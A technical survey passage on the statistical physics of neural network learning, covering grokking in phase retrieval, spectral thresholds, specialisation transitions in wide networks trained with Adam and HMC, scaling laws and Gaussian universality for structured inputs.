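Montanari and Wang trained a GeLU unit on phase retrieval with d = 5,000 and 87,500 examples (n/d = 17.5). At first the training loss falls while the test loss stays near its starting value and the cosine with the teacher stays close to zero, because the unit is fitting accidental patterns in the training data. After about 80 steps the cosine rises quickly to nearly 1 and the test loss falls to meet the training loss. Both end at around 0.6 instead of zero because one GeLU unit cannot reproduce z² for both positive and negative z.

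The delay is the time the student takes to escape along the negative eigenvalue. At d = 5,000 the starting overlap is about 0.014, so it has to grow 35-fold to reach 0.5. Spread over 80 steps, that is about 4.5% per step. Closer to the threshold the eigenvalue is closer to the edge of the band and the growth is slower. In a series of runs at the same d, with step size 0.5, the timing changed with the sample ratio as follows:

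| n/d | What happens |
|---|---|
| 5 | the cosine stays near zero throughout |
| 10 | learning sets in after about 300 steps |
| 15 | learning sets in after about 100 steps |
| 50 | learning is rapid, with almost no gap between training and test loss |

At n/d = 50 the delay nearly disappears because the escape is fast and the unit can hardly overfit with so many examples per weight. Grokking is therefore most visible at sample ratios moderately above the threshold. Runs with a ReLU unit and with the bounded quadratic unit had the same two stages. The mechanism accounts for grokking in this model, where the student must find a hidden direction and the gradient initially carries almost no information about it. These results do not establish whether the mechanism also explains the delays in larger networks on algorithmic tasks.

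### Earlier analyses of gradient flow

By 2020, physicists had described the eigenvalue mechanism for phase retrieval, and mathematicians knew that about d log³ d examples remove all bad minima from the loss, which guarantees success from any start. In *Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks* (2020), Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues asked whether a number of examples proportional to d is enough. They studied gradient flow, or gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Their student uses the same function as the teacher, z², and its weights keep a fixed length.

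In their simulations with d = 16,384, the training loss first drops to a plateau. At α = 6 it stays there, at α = 12 only some runs escape, and at α = 18 or 24 the loss soon falls to zero. To identify the plateau, they shuffled the labels so that they no longer depended on the inputs, and the loss settled at the same height. Until a student has some overlap with the teacher, it fits the real labels no better than random ones.

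They call the states on this plateau threshold states. These are minima that are only just stable, with a smallest Hessian eigenvalue of zero. As α grows, the BBP transition turns them into saddles with one downward direction, which points towards the teacher. Other bad minima may survive, but they matter little because gradient flow from a random start almost always heads for the threshold states.

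Predicting where this happens requires the joint distribution of the student's and teacher's outputs on the plateau. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues estimated it with an approximate form of the replica method and obtained α ≈ 13.8. But in simulations with d up to 8,192, most runs succeeded before α reached about 7. They could not explain the discrepancy.

Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota (2024), in *From Zero to Hero*, explained it by following the Hessian over time. They divided each squared error by 1 + z², which keeps large labels from dominating. With this loss there are three ranges of α in the limit of large d:

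- Below 1.13, the Hessian at a random start contains no information about the teacher, and gradient flow gets stuck.
- Between 1.13 and 6.55, the Hessian at the start has a downward direction with a positive overlap with the teacher, but this direction rotates away during the descent. The student again ends in a threshold state.
- Above 6.55, the threshold states themselves are unstable towards the teacher, and gradient flow succeeds.

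In the middle range, the useful direction exists only for a limited time, while the student needs a time proportional to log d to escape along it. For infinite d, the direction always disappears before the student escapes. But log d grows so slowly that the student can escape in time at any size a computer can handle. With d = 2,048 the overlap has to grow about 23-fold to reach 0.5, and with d = 1,000,000 it has to grow 500-fold, which takes only twice as long. In one run with d = 2,048 and α = 3.1, less than half the asymptotic threshold, gradient descent found the teacher. The apparent threshold in simulations should therefore rise slowly with log d.

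| Student and loss | Predicted threshold for large d | Simulations |
|---|---|---|
| z², squared error | 13.8 (approximate) | most runs succeed before α ≈ 7 |
| z², normalised squared error | 6.55 | some success at α = 3.1 |
| GeLU, Huber loss | 6.0 | success rate jumps near 6 |
| 9(1 − exp(−z²/9)), Huber loss | 3.6 | success rate jumps near 3.6 |

The rows use different losses as well as different students, so they do not rank the methods of calculation. Montanari and Wang consider the physicists' picture correct but point out that the physicists' calculations are not exact in general, even for infinite d. The rise in the GeLU unit's threshold from 4.35 to 6.05 is a milder form of the loss of information that Bonnaire and colleagues found. The race therefore affects the GeLU unit too, and at moderate d the unit may learn somewhat below α = 6.

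### Students with more units than the teacher

A wider student can do better with the same data. When Montanari and Wang used five GeLU units instead of one, the success rate jumped at about α = 3.5 instead of 6. They counted a run as successful if at least one unit found the teacher. When they used one unit per hundred dimensions, so that width grew with d, the threshold moved slightly back up. They could not determine whether the threshold keeps falling with width at fixed d, because wider networks took too much computation to simulate.

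Annesi, Bocchi and Cammarota (2026), in *Overparametrization Bends the Landscape*, calculated the effect of width on the Hessian at the random start. In their model the teacher's label is the average of p⋆ squared sums and the student's output is the average of p squared sums. The loss is the squared error divided by a + y, where a is a positive constant. More student units usually let the informative eigenvalue appear at a smaller sample ratio. In the limit of many units (still far fewer than d), the threshold becomes

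α = p⋆(a + 1)/2.

As a goes to zero, this tends to p⋆/2, the same as AMP's threshold for a committee of squared units. For p⋆ = 1, this limit is 1/2, the best possible value.

Extra student units help because they reduce the noise in the numbers gᵢ. With a single student unit, gᵢ depends on that unit's random sum for example i, which is unrelated to the teacher and acts as noise. With many units, the student's output averages to 1 on every input, and the noise disappears. What remains, up to a constant, is the spectral method with T(y) = (y − 1)/(y + a). When a is zero, T is exactly the function of Mondelli and Montanari at α = 1/2. But the gain depends on the loss. With a = 1 and one teacher unit, going from one student unit to infinitely many lowers the threshold only from 1.13 to 1.

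Width usually helps, but at some values of a, adding units raises the threshold slightly. Near these values, the eigenvector's overlap with the teacher jumps from zero to a positive value at the transition instead of growing gradually. Such abrupt transitions depend strongly on size, because the edge of the eigenvalue band is so thin that a finite matrix has no eigenvalues there, and the informative one sticks out early. The distance between the theoretical edge and the lowest ordinary eigenvalue shrinks only as 1/log d, compared with d^(−2/3) for a gradual transition. At d = 1,000 those are about 0.14 and 0.01, leaving out constants. Annesi and colleagues extrapolated how the overlap vanishes and concluded that in practice more units always help.

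Their calculation covers only the start of training. A direction that is visible at the start can fade during the descent, as happens for one unit when α is between 1.13 and 6.55. It is an open question how width affects the later threshold, where the states on the plateau become unstable.

Width can also make learning harder if the teacher has many units, because the student then has more ways to fit the data without finding the teacher. Nwemadji and colleagues used full-batch gradient descent to train students on data from noiseless committees of the same size, with ten hidden units and d = 500. The Bayes-optimal error is zero from one example per weight. Gradient descent reached the specialised solution only at about 2.3 examples per weight for ReLU units and 2.5 for sigmoidal ones. With fewer examples it ended in the memorisation state, in which no student unit matches a teacher unit.

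These sample ratios are also higher than the point at which the specialised solution becomes the typical minimum of the training loss. Nwemadji and colleagues suspect that gradient descent is attracted to rare configurations, which their theory of typical minima does not describe. They found a similar delay with a noisy version of gradient descent on sigmoidal units. It stayed specialised when started near the teacher's weights, at sample ratios where it did not specialise from a random start.

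## Networks as wide as their input

A committee machine keeps the same number of hidden units however large the input dimension d becomes. Hidden layers in practical networks are usually much wider, often about as wide as the input. To model them, theorists let the number of hidden units k grow in proportion to d and hold the width ratio γ = k/d fixed. The teacher's label is

y = (1/√k) [ v₁σ(z₁) + … + v_kσ(z_k) ] + noise,

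where zᵢ = wᵢ · x/√d is the weighted sum of unit i, σ is the activation function, v₁, …, v_k are the output weights (with mean square 1) and the noise is Gaussian with variance Δ.

### Why the number of examples grows as d²

This teacher has kd = γd² hidden weights. With d = 200 and γ = 0.5, that is 100 units and 20,000 weights. If the teacher's output has variance 1 and the label noise has variance 0.1, each label provides at most about 1.7 bits of information, so 2,000 examples (n = 10d) provide less than 0.2 bits per weight. If n grows only in proportion to d, the information per weight goes to zero as d grows. Theorists therefore hold the quadratic sample ratio α₂ = n/d² fixed, which gives α₂/γ examples per weight.

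The output weights add only k unknowns, which is negligible next to d² examples. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) showed in *Statistical physics of deep learning* that for large d the Bayes-optimal error is the same whether or not the student knows the output weights.

### Linear, quadratic and higher parts

We can split the teacher's output by expanding the activation function in Hermite polynomials:

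σ(z) = μ₁z + (μ₂/2!) He₂(z) + (μ₃/3!) He₃(z) + …

(A constant term would only shift all the labels.) Adding up the units degree by degree gives three kinds of terms, which depend on the weights in different ways:

| Part of the output | What the student must know | Unknown numbers at d = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | one vector, Σᵢ vᵢwᵢ | 200 |
| Quadratic | one symmetric d × d matrix, S = (1/√k) Σᵢ vᵢwᵢwᵢᵀ | 20,100 |
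| Cubic | a table with three indices | about 1.35 million |

With n of order d², the student has far more examples than it needs for the linear part and learns it almost perfectly. It has about as many examples as the matrix S has entries, so it can estimate the quadratic part with some error. The cubic part has too many entries to estimate one by one. At α₂ = 3, it has 1.35 million entries and the student has 120,000 examples.

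But all these numbers come from the same 20,000 weights. A student that finds the weights themselves therefore learns the linear, quadratic and higher parts together. As in a committee machine, this is specialisation. Before it happens, the parts of degree 3 and above act like additional Gaussian noise on the labels. With equal output weights of 1, the variance of this noise is

g(1) = μ₃²/3! + μ₄²/4! + …

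The activation function determines how a unit's variance divides among its linear, quadratic and higher parts. For ReLU, the linear part accounts for 73%, the quadratic part for 23% and the higher parts for 3%. For tanh(2z), the linear part accounts for 84% and the higher parts for 16%, while the quadratic part is zero because the function is odd.

### Quadratic units: estimating a matrix

When σ(z) = z², there are no higher parts, and the label depends on the weights only through the matrix S. Maillard, Troiani and colleagues solved this case in 2024, in *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*. Since the label is a sum of the entries of S with known coefficients x_a x_b, learning the teacher amounts to a linear regression whose unknown is a matrix.

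The student cannot recover the weights in this case, even from unlimited data. Suppose the output weights are all equal and the hidden weights are Gaussian. Rotating the k weight vectors among themselves leaves S unchanged, and the rotated vectors are just as probable as the originals. For k = 100 these rotations have 4,950 free parameters, so the labels depend on only 15,050 independent combinations of the 20,000 weights.

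A fast algorithm called GAMP-RIE, a relative of AMP, estimates the matrix S itself. In each round it uses the labels to produce a noisy copy of S, then cleans it by keeping its eigenvectors and shrinking its eigenvalues. The shrinking replaces the tanh that AMP applies to each binary weight, and it depends only on the typical spectrum of S, which the student is given.

Barbier and colleagues extended the algorithm to other activation functions. Their version estimates the linear part by a regularised linear regression and subtracts it from the labels. It then runs GAMP-RIE on what remains and treats the higher parts as noise. The resulting error ε_uni on new inputs, not counting the label noise, satisfies two equations:

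ε_uni = g(1) + (μ₂²/2) · M(x), x = α₂μ₂²/(Δ + ε_uni).

Here M(x) is the smallest possible error in estimating S from an observation with Gaussian noise at signal-to-noise ratio x. When x is large and γ is at most 1, M(x) is about (2γ − γ²)/x, where 2γ − γ² is proportional to the number of free parameters in S.

For ReLU units with γ = 0.5, α₂ = 5 and Δ = 0.0001, the equations give x ≈ 65 and ε_uni ≈ 0.0122. Of this error, 0.0113 is the variance g(1) of the higher parts, so even infinitely many examples would lower the error by only 8%.

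### The universal phase and the specialisation phase

Barbier and colleagues calculated the Bayes-optimal error for general activation functions, including ReLU and tanh, and found two phases.

In the universal phase, at small α₂, even the Bayes-optimal learner cannot get its error below ε_uni. Its units have no overlap with the teacher's units, and it learns only the best quadratic approximation of the teacher. The phase is called universal because the error does not depend on the distribution of the hidden weights, as long as they have mean 0 and variance 1, so binary and Gaussian weights give the same curve. Tanh units have no quadratic part to learn, so their error stays constant in this phase, at about 0.10 for tanh(2z).

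In the specialisation phase, above a threshold value of α₂, student units align with teacher units and the student starts to learn the higher parts as well. For ReLU units with γ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.0001, the threshold depends on the output weights:

| Output weights | Specialisation threshold α₂ | Examples per hidden weight |
|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| +1 or −1 at random | 0.12 | 0.24 |
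| Gaussian | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Specialisation can begin with fewer than one example per weight because each nearly noiseless label contains several bits of information, and because only part of the information about the weights is needed at first. At α₂ = 5, far inside the specialisation phase, the optimal error is 0.000011, about a thousand times smaller than ε_uni.

The output weights matter because unit i contributes a signal proportional to vᵢ². If the weights are all equal, the units specialise together. Barbier and colleagues also tried output weights of ±1/√5 and ±3/√5 in equal numbers, where the units with the larger weights carry 90% of the signal. With tanh(2z) units, γ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, these units specialise first. The others follow at α₂ ≈ 5, and the error falls only slightly. If the output weights are Gaussian, the units specialise in a continuous sequence of transitions, from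 the strongest to the weakest.

### Why the unspecialised state persists

The simplest case has equal output weights and an activation function without linear or quadratic part. The free entropy then depends on a single number Q, the overlap between a student unit and its teacher unit. For Gaussian weights it is, per weight and up to a constant, the highest value of

f(Q) = ½ [ Q + ln(1 − Q) − (α₂/γ) · ln(Δ + g(1) − g(Q)) ],

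where g(Q) = μ₃²Q³/3! + μ₄²Q⁴/4! + …

The first two terms are the same as for a single-index teacher with Gaussian weights, and α₂/γ replaces the sample ratio, but g is different. For small Q, the first two terms lower f by Q²/4, while the labels raise it only in proportion to Q³. So f has a local maximum at Q = 0 for every α₂.

For the activation He₃/√6, g(Q) is Q³. With Δ = 0.1, a second peak at Q ≈ 0.86 becomes the highest at about 1.28 examples per weight. Above that ratio, the Bayes-optimal learner is specialised, but an algorithm that starts near Q = 0 stays at the lower peak.

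Units need fewer examples to specialise when they do so together, because each unit that aligns with the teacher reduces the unexplained variation in the labels. A single unit that specialised while all the others remained unknown would need about 1.60 examples per weight instead of 1.28.

### Which formulas are conjectured to be exact

Barbier and colleagues derived their results with the replica method, which is not rigorous. They also assumed that, on a new input, the outputs of several students drawn from the posterior are jointly Gaussian. In a test with d = 300, the outputs of teacher and student closely followed the predicted Gaussian distributions.

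How much confidence the formulas deserve depends on the activation function:

- For one hidden layer and an activation without a quadratic part, such as tanh, they conjecture that the formula is exact. They have a partial proof for the simplest case above, which still assumes the Gaussian outputs and assumes that the overlaps settle to fixed values.
- For any number of layers, they are confident that it is exact if the activation has neither a linear nor a quadratic part.
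- For ReLU, and for tanh with two hidden layers, the derivation replaces a complicated distribution of matrices with a simpler one that has the same average overlaps. They can neither confirm nor rule out that the result is exact.

Quadratic units are a check on the third group, because a rigorous theorem covers them when the weights are Gaussian. When γ is below about 1, the general formula appears to favour a specialised solution, which the rotation symmetry rules out. The free entropy is off by at most about 1%, and Barbier and colleagues suspect that numerical errors in evaluating a very flat potential may be responsible. In another test, with activation He₂/√2 + He₃/6, the overlap between the teacher's and the simulated student's quadratic parts ended about 1% away from the prediction.

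### Where sampling and training stop

Barbier and colleagues first used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) to test whether algorithms reach the specialised solution. HMC samples weights from the posterior by moving them like particles that roll over a landscape and receive random pushes. If HMC starts at the teacher's weights, it stays in the specialised state and its error follows the theory.

From random weights, the sampler quickly reaches the error of the universal solution and stalls there. This plateau appeared with ReLU units at α₂ = 3, with output weights of ±1/√5 and ±3/√5, and with tanh(2z) units at α₂ = 2.5, with equal output weights. Both tests used γ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1. The sampler eventually leaves the plateau, but the time this takes grows rapidly with d. In tests with binary hidden weights, which used a different sampler, the student specialised only when it started from the teacher's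 weights.

A single draw from the posterior has twice the squared error of the posterior average because of the Nishimori identity. More generally, if the posterior average has error ε_uni, an average over M independent draws has error (1 + 1/M)ε_uni. Simulations confirm that this rule also holds on the plateau.

They then trained students with Adam, a common variant of stochastic gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. In these runs α₂ = 5, γ = 0.5, Δ = 0.0001, the teacher's output weights were equal, and the student had to learn its own. With ReLU units, Adam stopped at 2ε_uni, the same error as a single draw from HMC. With tanh(2z) units, it stopped close to ε_uni, probably because an unspecialised tanh student only has to fit a linear function, which ordinary optimisers do nearly as well as the Bayes-optimal learner.

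A wider student plateaus at a lower error. For a ReLU teacher with 100 hidden units, d = 200, α₂ = 4 and Δ = 0.03, a student with 500 units reached an error of about 1.2ε_uni, which is the error of an average over five posterior draws. Barbier and colleagues interpret the wide student as five unspecialised students, with the output weights averaging their outputs. The wider student's error did not fall below ε_uni, and they conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm gets below ε_uni when the output weights are discrete.

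In phase retrieval, extra units help the student find the hidden direction, but in the wide networks tested here they only average out the randomness of students that have not found the teacher's units.

### How the escape time grows with d

Barbier and colleagues counted how many Adam updates the student needed to get below errors of 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012, all slightly below ε_uni. They used ReLU units and the same γ, α₂ and Δ as in the Adam runs above. At each d they chose the batch size that needed the fewest updates and averaged over 10 teachers. They repeated the test with HMC on the activation He₂/√2 + He₃/6, at α₂ = 1 and Δ = 0.1, and measured the time until the student's overlap rose above its plateau value. In both tests they fixed the student's output weights to the teacher's.

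They fitted an exponential, exp(ad + b), and a power law, ad^b, to the times. The table gives the range of the misfit, χ², over the three cutoffs, with lower values meaning a better fit.

| Output weights | Adam, exponential | Adam, power law | HMC, exponential | HMC, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 5.6 to 21.1 | 26.5 to 61.1 | 1.1 to 2.2 | 6.4 to 8.0 |
| +1 or −1 | 4.5 to 12.7 | 12.0 to 17.4 | 1.7 to 2.1 | 7.7 to 8.6 |
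| Uniform | 1.4 to 5.1 | 3.8 to 8.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Gaussian | 0.8 to 3.0 | 0.6 to 2.3 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.6 |

If the output weights are all equal or ±1, the exponential fits better at every cutoff for both algorithms. For uniform output weights, it fits better at two of three cutoffs. For Gaussian output weights, the two fits are about equally good, so the results are inconclusive. With Gaussian weights, a few strong units can specialise early and reduce the noise for the others, so the search may be easier. In the theory, too, the specialised solution with the lowest error is always optimal for Gaussian weights, and there is no range of α₂ in which a worse solution has higher free entropy.

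The fits cover only networks small enough to escape, and over such a limited range of d, a slow exponential can look like a steep power law. With equal output weights, even the exponential fits the Adam data poorly at the highest cutoff.

Exponential scaling in d, rather than in the number of weights γd², would make sense if units can specialise one at a time, because a single unit has only d weights and the barrier it has to cross would be of order d.

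When the output weights were all equal and fixed to the teacher's values, a student trained with Adam specialised after about 10,000 to 100,000 updates. When it also had to learn the output weights, it needed at least ten times as many updates but reached a lower final error.

### Two or more hidden layers

A student with two hidden layers has to recover two weight matrices, W₁ next to the input and W₂ above it, and it learns W₁ first. In the formula of Barbier and colleagues, the overlap of the second layer appears only multiplied by g(Q₁), where Q₁ is the overlap of the first layer. So if Q₁ is zero, the labels contain no usable information about the individual weights in W₂. If g(Q) were Q³, a first-layer overlap of 0.5 would reduce the signal about the second layer to one eighth of its full strength.

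The first layer also has an advantage because some of its units influence the label much more than others, and the student learns those units early. Tanh has a linear part, so some of the first layer's output reaches the label directly, weighted by sums over the second layer's weights. These sums are Gaussian even if all the output weights are equal, so they vary from unit to unit.

For tanh(2z) units with both layers half as wide as the input and Δ = 0.2, the overlaps in HMC runs that started at the teacher agreed with the predictions. With Gaussian output weights, the first layer specialises before the second, which follows smoothly at α₂ ≈ 2.8, starting with the weights between the strongest units. With equal output weights, the student learns the second layer abruptly, together with the product W₂W₁. It can in principle learn this product without knowing W₁ and W₂ separately, as it can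 learn the matrix S in a network with one hidden layer.

In this model, the order from inner to outer layers arises only because information about the second layer has to pass through the first. In *How AI Learns*, Foffano quotes Minh-Toan Nguyen, one of the researchers, calling this order "somehow intuitive" because deeper layers build more abstract features on basic ones. The model's planted weights, however, are random and contain no such hierarchy.

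From a random start, with α₂ = 4 and equal output weights, HMC stopped at a new kind of plateau, where the first layer had specialised and the second had not. Its error of 0.2 matched one of the theory's lower peaks. Full specialisation appeared only in a small network with d = 50. Adam, tested with much weaker label noise, did not learn even the first layer and stopped near the error of the universal solution. Barbier and colleagues do not know why HMC gets further than Adam.

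For three or more layers, they removed the linear part from tanh(2z) to simplify the theory. All layers then specialise at the same α₂, but the overlap is lower in each successive layer. Deeper teachers also need more examples per layer. The formula applies to any number of hidden layers, but the simulations use at most three, with d ≤ 50.

### Output weights that decay: one unit after another

In the cases above, the output weights are of similar size. In *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, Nguyen and Barbier (2026) study one-hidden-layer teachers whose output weights decay as a power of their rank, vᵢ ∝ i^(−s), with s above ½. They omit the factor 1/√k and scale the weights so that their squares sum to 1. For s = 1 and many units, the first unit carries 61% of the signal and the first ten carry 94%. The activation functions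 have no quadratic part.

They consider one unit at a time, much as Defilippis and colleagues did for committee machines with many units. From the point of view of unit i, the label contains a signal of strength vᵢ², plus the label noise, plus whatever the student does not yet know about the other units. This last part has variance ε, the student's current error. The signal-to-noise ratio of unit i, multiplied by the number of examples per dimension, is therefore

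λᵢ = (n/d) vᵢ²/(Δ + ε),

and the overlap of the unit is the value of q that maximises

λᵢ g(q) + q + ln(1 − q).

The student has already learned the linear part, so the lowest-order term in g is cubic in q. As in the network with equal output weights, q = 0 is always a peak, and a higher peak appears only when λᵢ passes a threshold. For He₃/√6 this threshold is about 1.46, where the overlap jumps from 0 to about 0.65.

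Because vᵢ² decreases with i, the units pass the threshold one by one as n grows. The number of learnable units, k_c, follows from setting λ equal to the threshold for the last of them. If ε is small compared with Δ, this gives k_c^(2s) ∝ n/d. Each learned unit adds an error of roughly Δd/n, and each unlearned unit adds its entire signal, vᵢ². For s above ½ the two totals are of the same order, so

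ε ∝ k_c d/n ∝ (n/d)^(1/(2s) − 1).

Once n is well above the order of k^(2s)d, the student has learned all k units. More data then only improves the estimates, and the error falls as 1/n.

Solving the equations for He₃/√6 units, s = 1, Δ = 0.1 and a very wide teacher gives these numbers:

| n/d | Learnable units | Error on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 28 | 0.037 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 0.017 |
| 4,000 | 124 | 0.0083 |
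| 16,000 | 253 | 0.0041 |

Four times as much data doubles the number of learnable units and halves the error, which matches the exponent of −½ for s = 1. In *The quantization model of neural scaling*, Michaud and colleagues had modelled the power laws observed in large neural networks by assuming that networks acquire separate pieces of knowledge in order of usefulness. Here the same behaviour follows from the teacher's structure.

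#### How close Adam comes

Nguyen and Barbier trained students with Adam on a teacher with 100 tanh(2z) units, d = 200, s = 1 and Δ = 0.01. The best student width was close to k_c. Much wider students fitted noise in directions that the data could not determine. With 40,000 examples, a narrower student did better than one with all 100 units. With k_c units, or with the best width from a search in steps of ten, the error fell at roughly the predicted rates, first as n^(−½) and then as 1/n. The second stage was somewhat slower than predicted, because Adam did not learn the weakest 5% or so of the units.

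Adam does much better here than on the teachers with equal output weights because most of the signal comes from a few strong units. In the second row of the table, the first unit has λ ≈ 5,000, more than 3,000 times the threshold, so even an algorithm whose threshold is far higher than the Bayes-optimal learner's finds it. When the output weights are equal and n is proportional to d², every unit has a λ of order 1.

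It is less clear whether Adam would keep the same exponents for larger d. Nguyen and Barbier conjecture that Adam's threshold for each unit is higher than the optimal one by a constant factor, which would leave the exponents unchanged. However, they report that Defilippis and colleagues found a different exponent for AMP with some activation functions, where the correction depends on the noise sensitivity exponent.

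The theory is heuristic. Nguyen and Barbier assume, among other things, that the uncertain contribution of the other units is Gaussian. They say rigorous results for such wide networks are few and limited to simpler settings. Their predicted overlaps agreed with those from HMC runs, but the runs started with the learnable units already at the teacher's weights, so they do not test the predicted number of learnable units.

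With two hidden layers of width proportional to d, the decay of the output weights no longer affects the exponent. The student learns only the linear part until n is of order k₁d, where k₁ is the width of the first layer. It then learns the first layer and the strongest units of the second in a single jump. After that, the error falls in proportion to k₁d/n for every choice of output weights, because the second layer spreads the signal over all the first-layer units and the student has to learn them all.

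## Inputs with structure, from correlated Gaussians to images

The calculations so far assume that every input is a list of independent Gaussian numbers. The pixels of a photograph are not Gaussian, and they are not independent because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness. Whether the results still apply depends mainly on how the labels relate to this structure.

### Gaussian universality

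The teacher and student use an input only through weighted sums of its entries. If the entries are independent and no single weight dominates, the central limit theorem makes each sum nearly Gaussian, whatever the distribution of the entries. The student's error then depends on the inputs only through their mean and covariance. Theorists call this Gaussian universality.

If the inputs are Gaussian with covariance matrix C, the overlap that matters is the correlation between the two weighted sums,

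m = (w · Cw⋆) / √( (w · Cw)(w⋆ · Cw⋆) ).

With this definition, a student of a sign teacher still mislabels a fraction arccos(m)/π of new inputs.

Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, separate three claims that are all called Gaussian universality. The first is that the error is the same as on Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance. The second is that the trained student's weighted sum on a new input is Gaussian, and the third is that the trained weights are Gaussian.

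Mathematicians have proved the claim about the error in several settings. Many proofs replace the original inputs with Gaussian ones, one at a time, and bound how much each replacement can change the result. The proofs cover linear students with squared error under a range of input distributions. Yaakoubi and colleagues point out that, for other losses, the proofs of Montanari and Saeed (2022) in effect assume that the student's weighted sum is Gaussian.

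Universality can hold even when the entries depend strongly on each other. In a random-feature model, the input passes through a layer of fixed random weights and the student trains only the output weights. *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features* (2020) proves that the training and test errors match those of a Gaussian model. *Deterministic equivalent and error universality of deep random features learning* (2023) conjectures the same for several random layers. Both papers assume that the number of examples is proportional to d. With order d² examples, the equivalence can fail. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) restores it by using a model that is Gaussian only when a few hidden variables are held fixed.

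Defilippis and colleagues expect their thresholds for noisy labels and wide committees to extend to much larger classes of inputs, but prove them only for inputs with independent Gaussian entries.

### When the labels follow the clusters

Suppose the inputs form two clusters centred at μ and −μ, with Gaussian noise of variance 1. Let μ have length 2 and d be 10,000. A random teacher has a cosine of about 0.01 with μ, so the clusters shift its weighted sum by only ±0.02, which is negligible next to the noise.

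If the teacher's weights point along μ, the weighted sum is ±2 plus noise, so its distribution has two peaks. A Gaussian with the same variance, 5, puts 3.6% of the inputs within 0.1 of the teacher's dividing line. The true figure is 1.1%, so the Gaussian model overestimates the number of these borderline inputs by more than a factor of three.

Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) used a replica calculation in *Are Gaussian data all you need?* to work out when such clusters matter. The errors equal those for a single Gaussian if all clusters have the same covariance, the teacher's weights are unrelated to the centres, and the loss and teacher are symmetric under a change of sign. This universality breaks if the clusters' covariances differ strongly or the teacher's weights correlate even slightly with the centres.

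They tested this on three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They passed the images through a random feature map and took the labels from a random teacher. The training errors of linear and logistic regression followed the formula for independent Gaussian inputs.

But the agreement for linear regression is weak evidence, and the logistic results are the better test. With a linear teacher and label noise of variance Δ, fitting d weights to n examples absorbs d of the n noise components, so the training error is Δ(1 − 1/α) for any inputs that span all d directions.

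Squared error is also special because Gaussian inputs can predict the test error even when the student's weighted sum is not Gaussian. Yaakoubi and colleagues trained a linear student on 50 examples, each with 30 independent entries drawn from two-humped distributions. The weighted sum was visibly non-Gaussian, but with squared error, Gaussian inputs with the same covariance gave the right test error. The Gaussian prediction failed when they mixed some absolute error into the loss.

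Their explanation is that the student's weighted sum behaves like μ_w · x plus independent Gaussian noise, where μ_w is the average of the trained weights over training sets. The sum is therefore Gaussian only if μ_w · x is. The derivation relies on an unproved extension of a theorem for Gaussian matrices. The explanation also fits their MNIST experiment, where a linear classifier separated two classes of images. The weighted sums were not Gaussian, and the Gaussian prediction of the error was wrong.

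### Wide networks on correlated inputs and MNIST

Barbier and colleagues extended their theory of networks as wide as the input to structured inputs. A Gaussian input with covariance C is C^(1/2) times a Gaussian vector with independent entries. One can therefore keep the inputs independent and move C^(1/2) into the first-layer weights, which makes the weights within each unit correlated.

If the activation function has no quadratic part, as with tanh, only the term for estimating the weights changes in the free-entropy formula. For Gaussian weights and a signal of strength r, the student learns ½ ln(1 + rs) nats per weight, averaged over the eigenvalues s of C. At r = 10, this is 1.20 nats if all eigenvalues are 1. If half of them are 2 and the other half 0, it is 0.76 nats, because half of the directions no longer affect the labels.

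Structure of this kind lowers the optimal error. In the tests, C was the covariance of inputs that a random linear layer produces from d₀ independent Gaussian numbers. The predicted error was lower when d₀/d was small and quickly approached the curve for independent inputs as d₀/d grew. The simulations used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo started at the teacher's weights, so they test the optimal error but not how hard it is to reach.

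For activations with a quadratic part, such as ReLU, the problem is open even for Gaussian inputs. The student would have to estimate the matrix S multiplied on both sides by C^(1/2), and the known solution relies on a rotational symmetry that this multiplication destroys.

For non-Gaussian inputs, they used the same formula with the covariance of the data. In one test, they passed Gaussian vectors through a random ReLU layer with twice as many outputs as inputs. In the other, they used MNIST images, which they shrank from 28 × 28 to 12 × 12 pixels by averaging blocks of pixels, so d = 144, and then centred and rescaled. The 60,000 training images allow quadratic sample ratios up to about 2.9. In both tests, a random teacher with tanh(2z) units and half as many hidden units as inputs generated the labels, with noise of variance 0.1. They gave the student the teacher's output weights.

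The measured errors followed the theory for the synthetic inputs. For MNIST, they followed it at larger sample ratios but departed from it at small ones. Barbier and colleagues suggest that a few very large eigenvalues of the images' covariance are responsible. The theory uses only the overall density of eigenvalues, which a handful among 144 barely changes. But the images vary most along the directions of these large eigenvalues, so those directions can strongly affect the labels and probably account for much of what a student can learn from few examples.

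A random network generates the labels in this test, so the task does not involve recognising digits. The test therefore leaves out the relation between labels and clusters that broke universality in the linear models.

### More variance along the teacher's direction

Correlated inputs can also speed up the search for the teacher. Suppose the inputs have d = 10,000 dimensions, with variance 100 along the teacher's weights and variance 1 in every other direction. A random student has a cosine of about 0.01 with the teacher. Inputs are ten times larger along the teacher's direction, so that direction contributes about 0.1 to the student's weighted sum, while all other directions together contribute about 1. The overlap, measured as the correlation between the student's and teacher's weighted sums, therefore starts near 0.1 instead of 0.01.

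In the drift equation for online SGD, the dimension d enters through the sideways part of each step. Here the total input variance is about 101 times the variance along the teacher's direction, so an effective dimension of 101 replaces d = 10,000. For a teacher with information exponent k = 4, this lowers the estimate of d³/2 examples from 500 billion to about 515,000.

Braun, Minh and Imaizumi (2025), in *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data*, proved a bound of this form for plain online SGD. If m₀ is the starting overlap and D the effective dimension, about D/m₀^(2k−4) examples are enough for weak recovery when k is 3 or more, apart from a factor that may grow arbitrarily slowly. The algorithm doesn't require the covariance as an input. The proof assumes a single ReLU unit, bounded labels and a positive starting overlap, and it uses the loss 1 − yŷ, where ŷ is the student's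 output, instead of the squared error.

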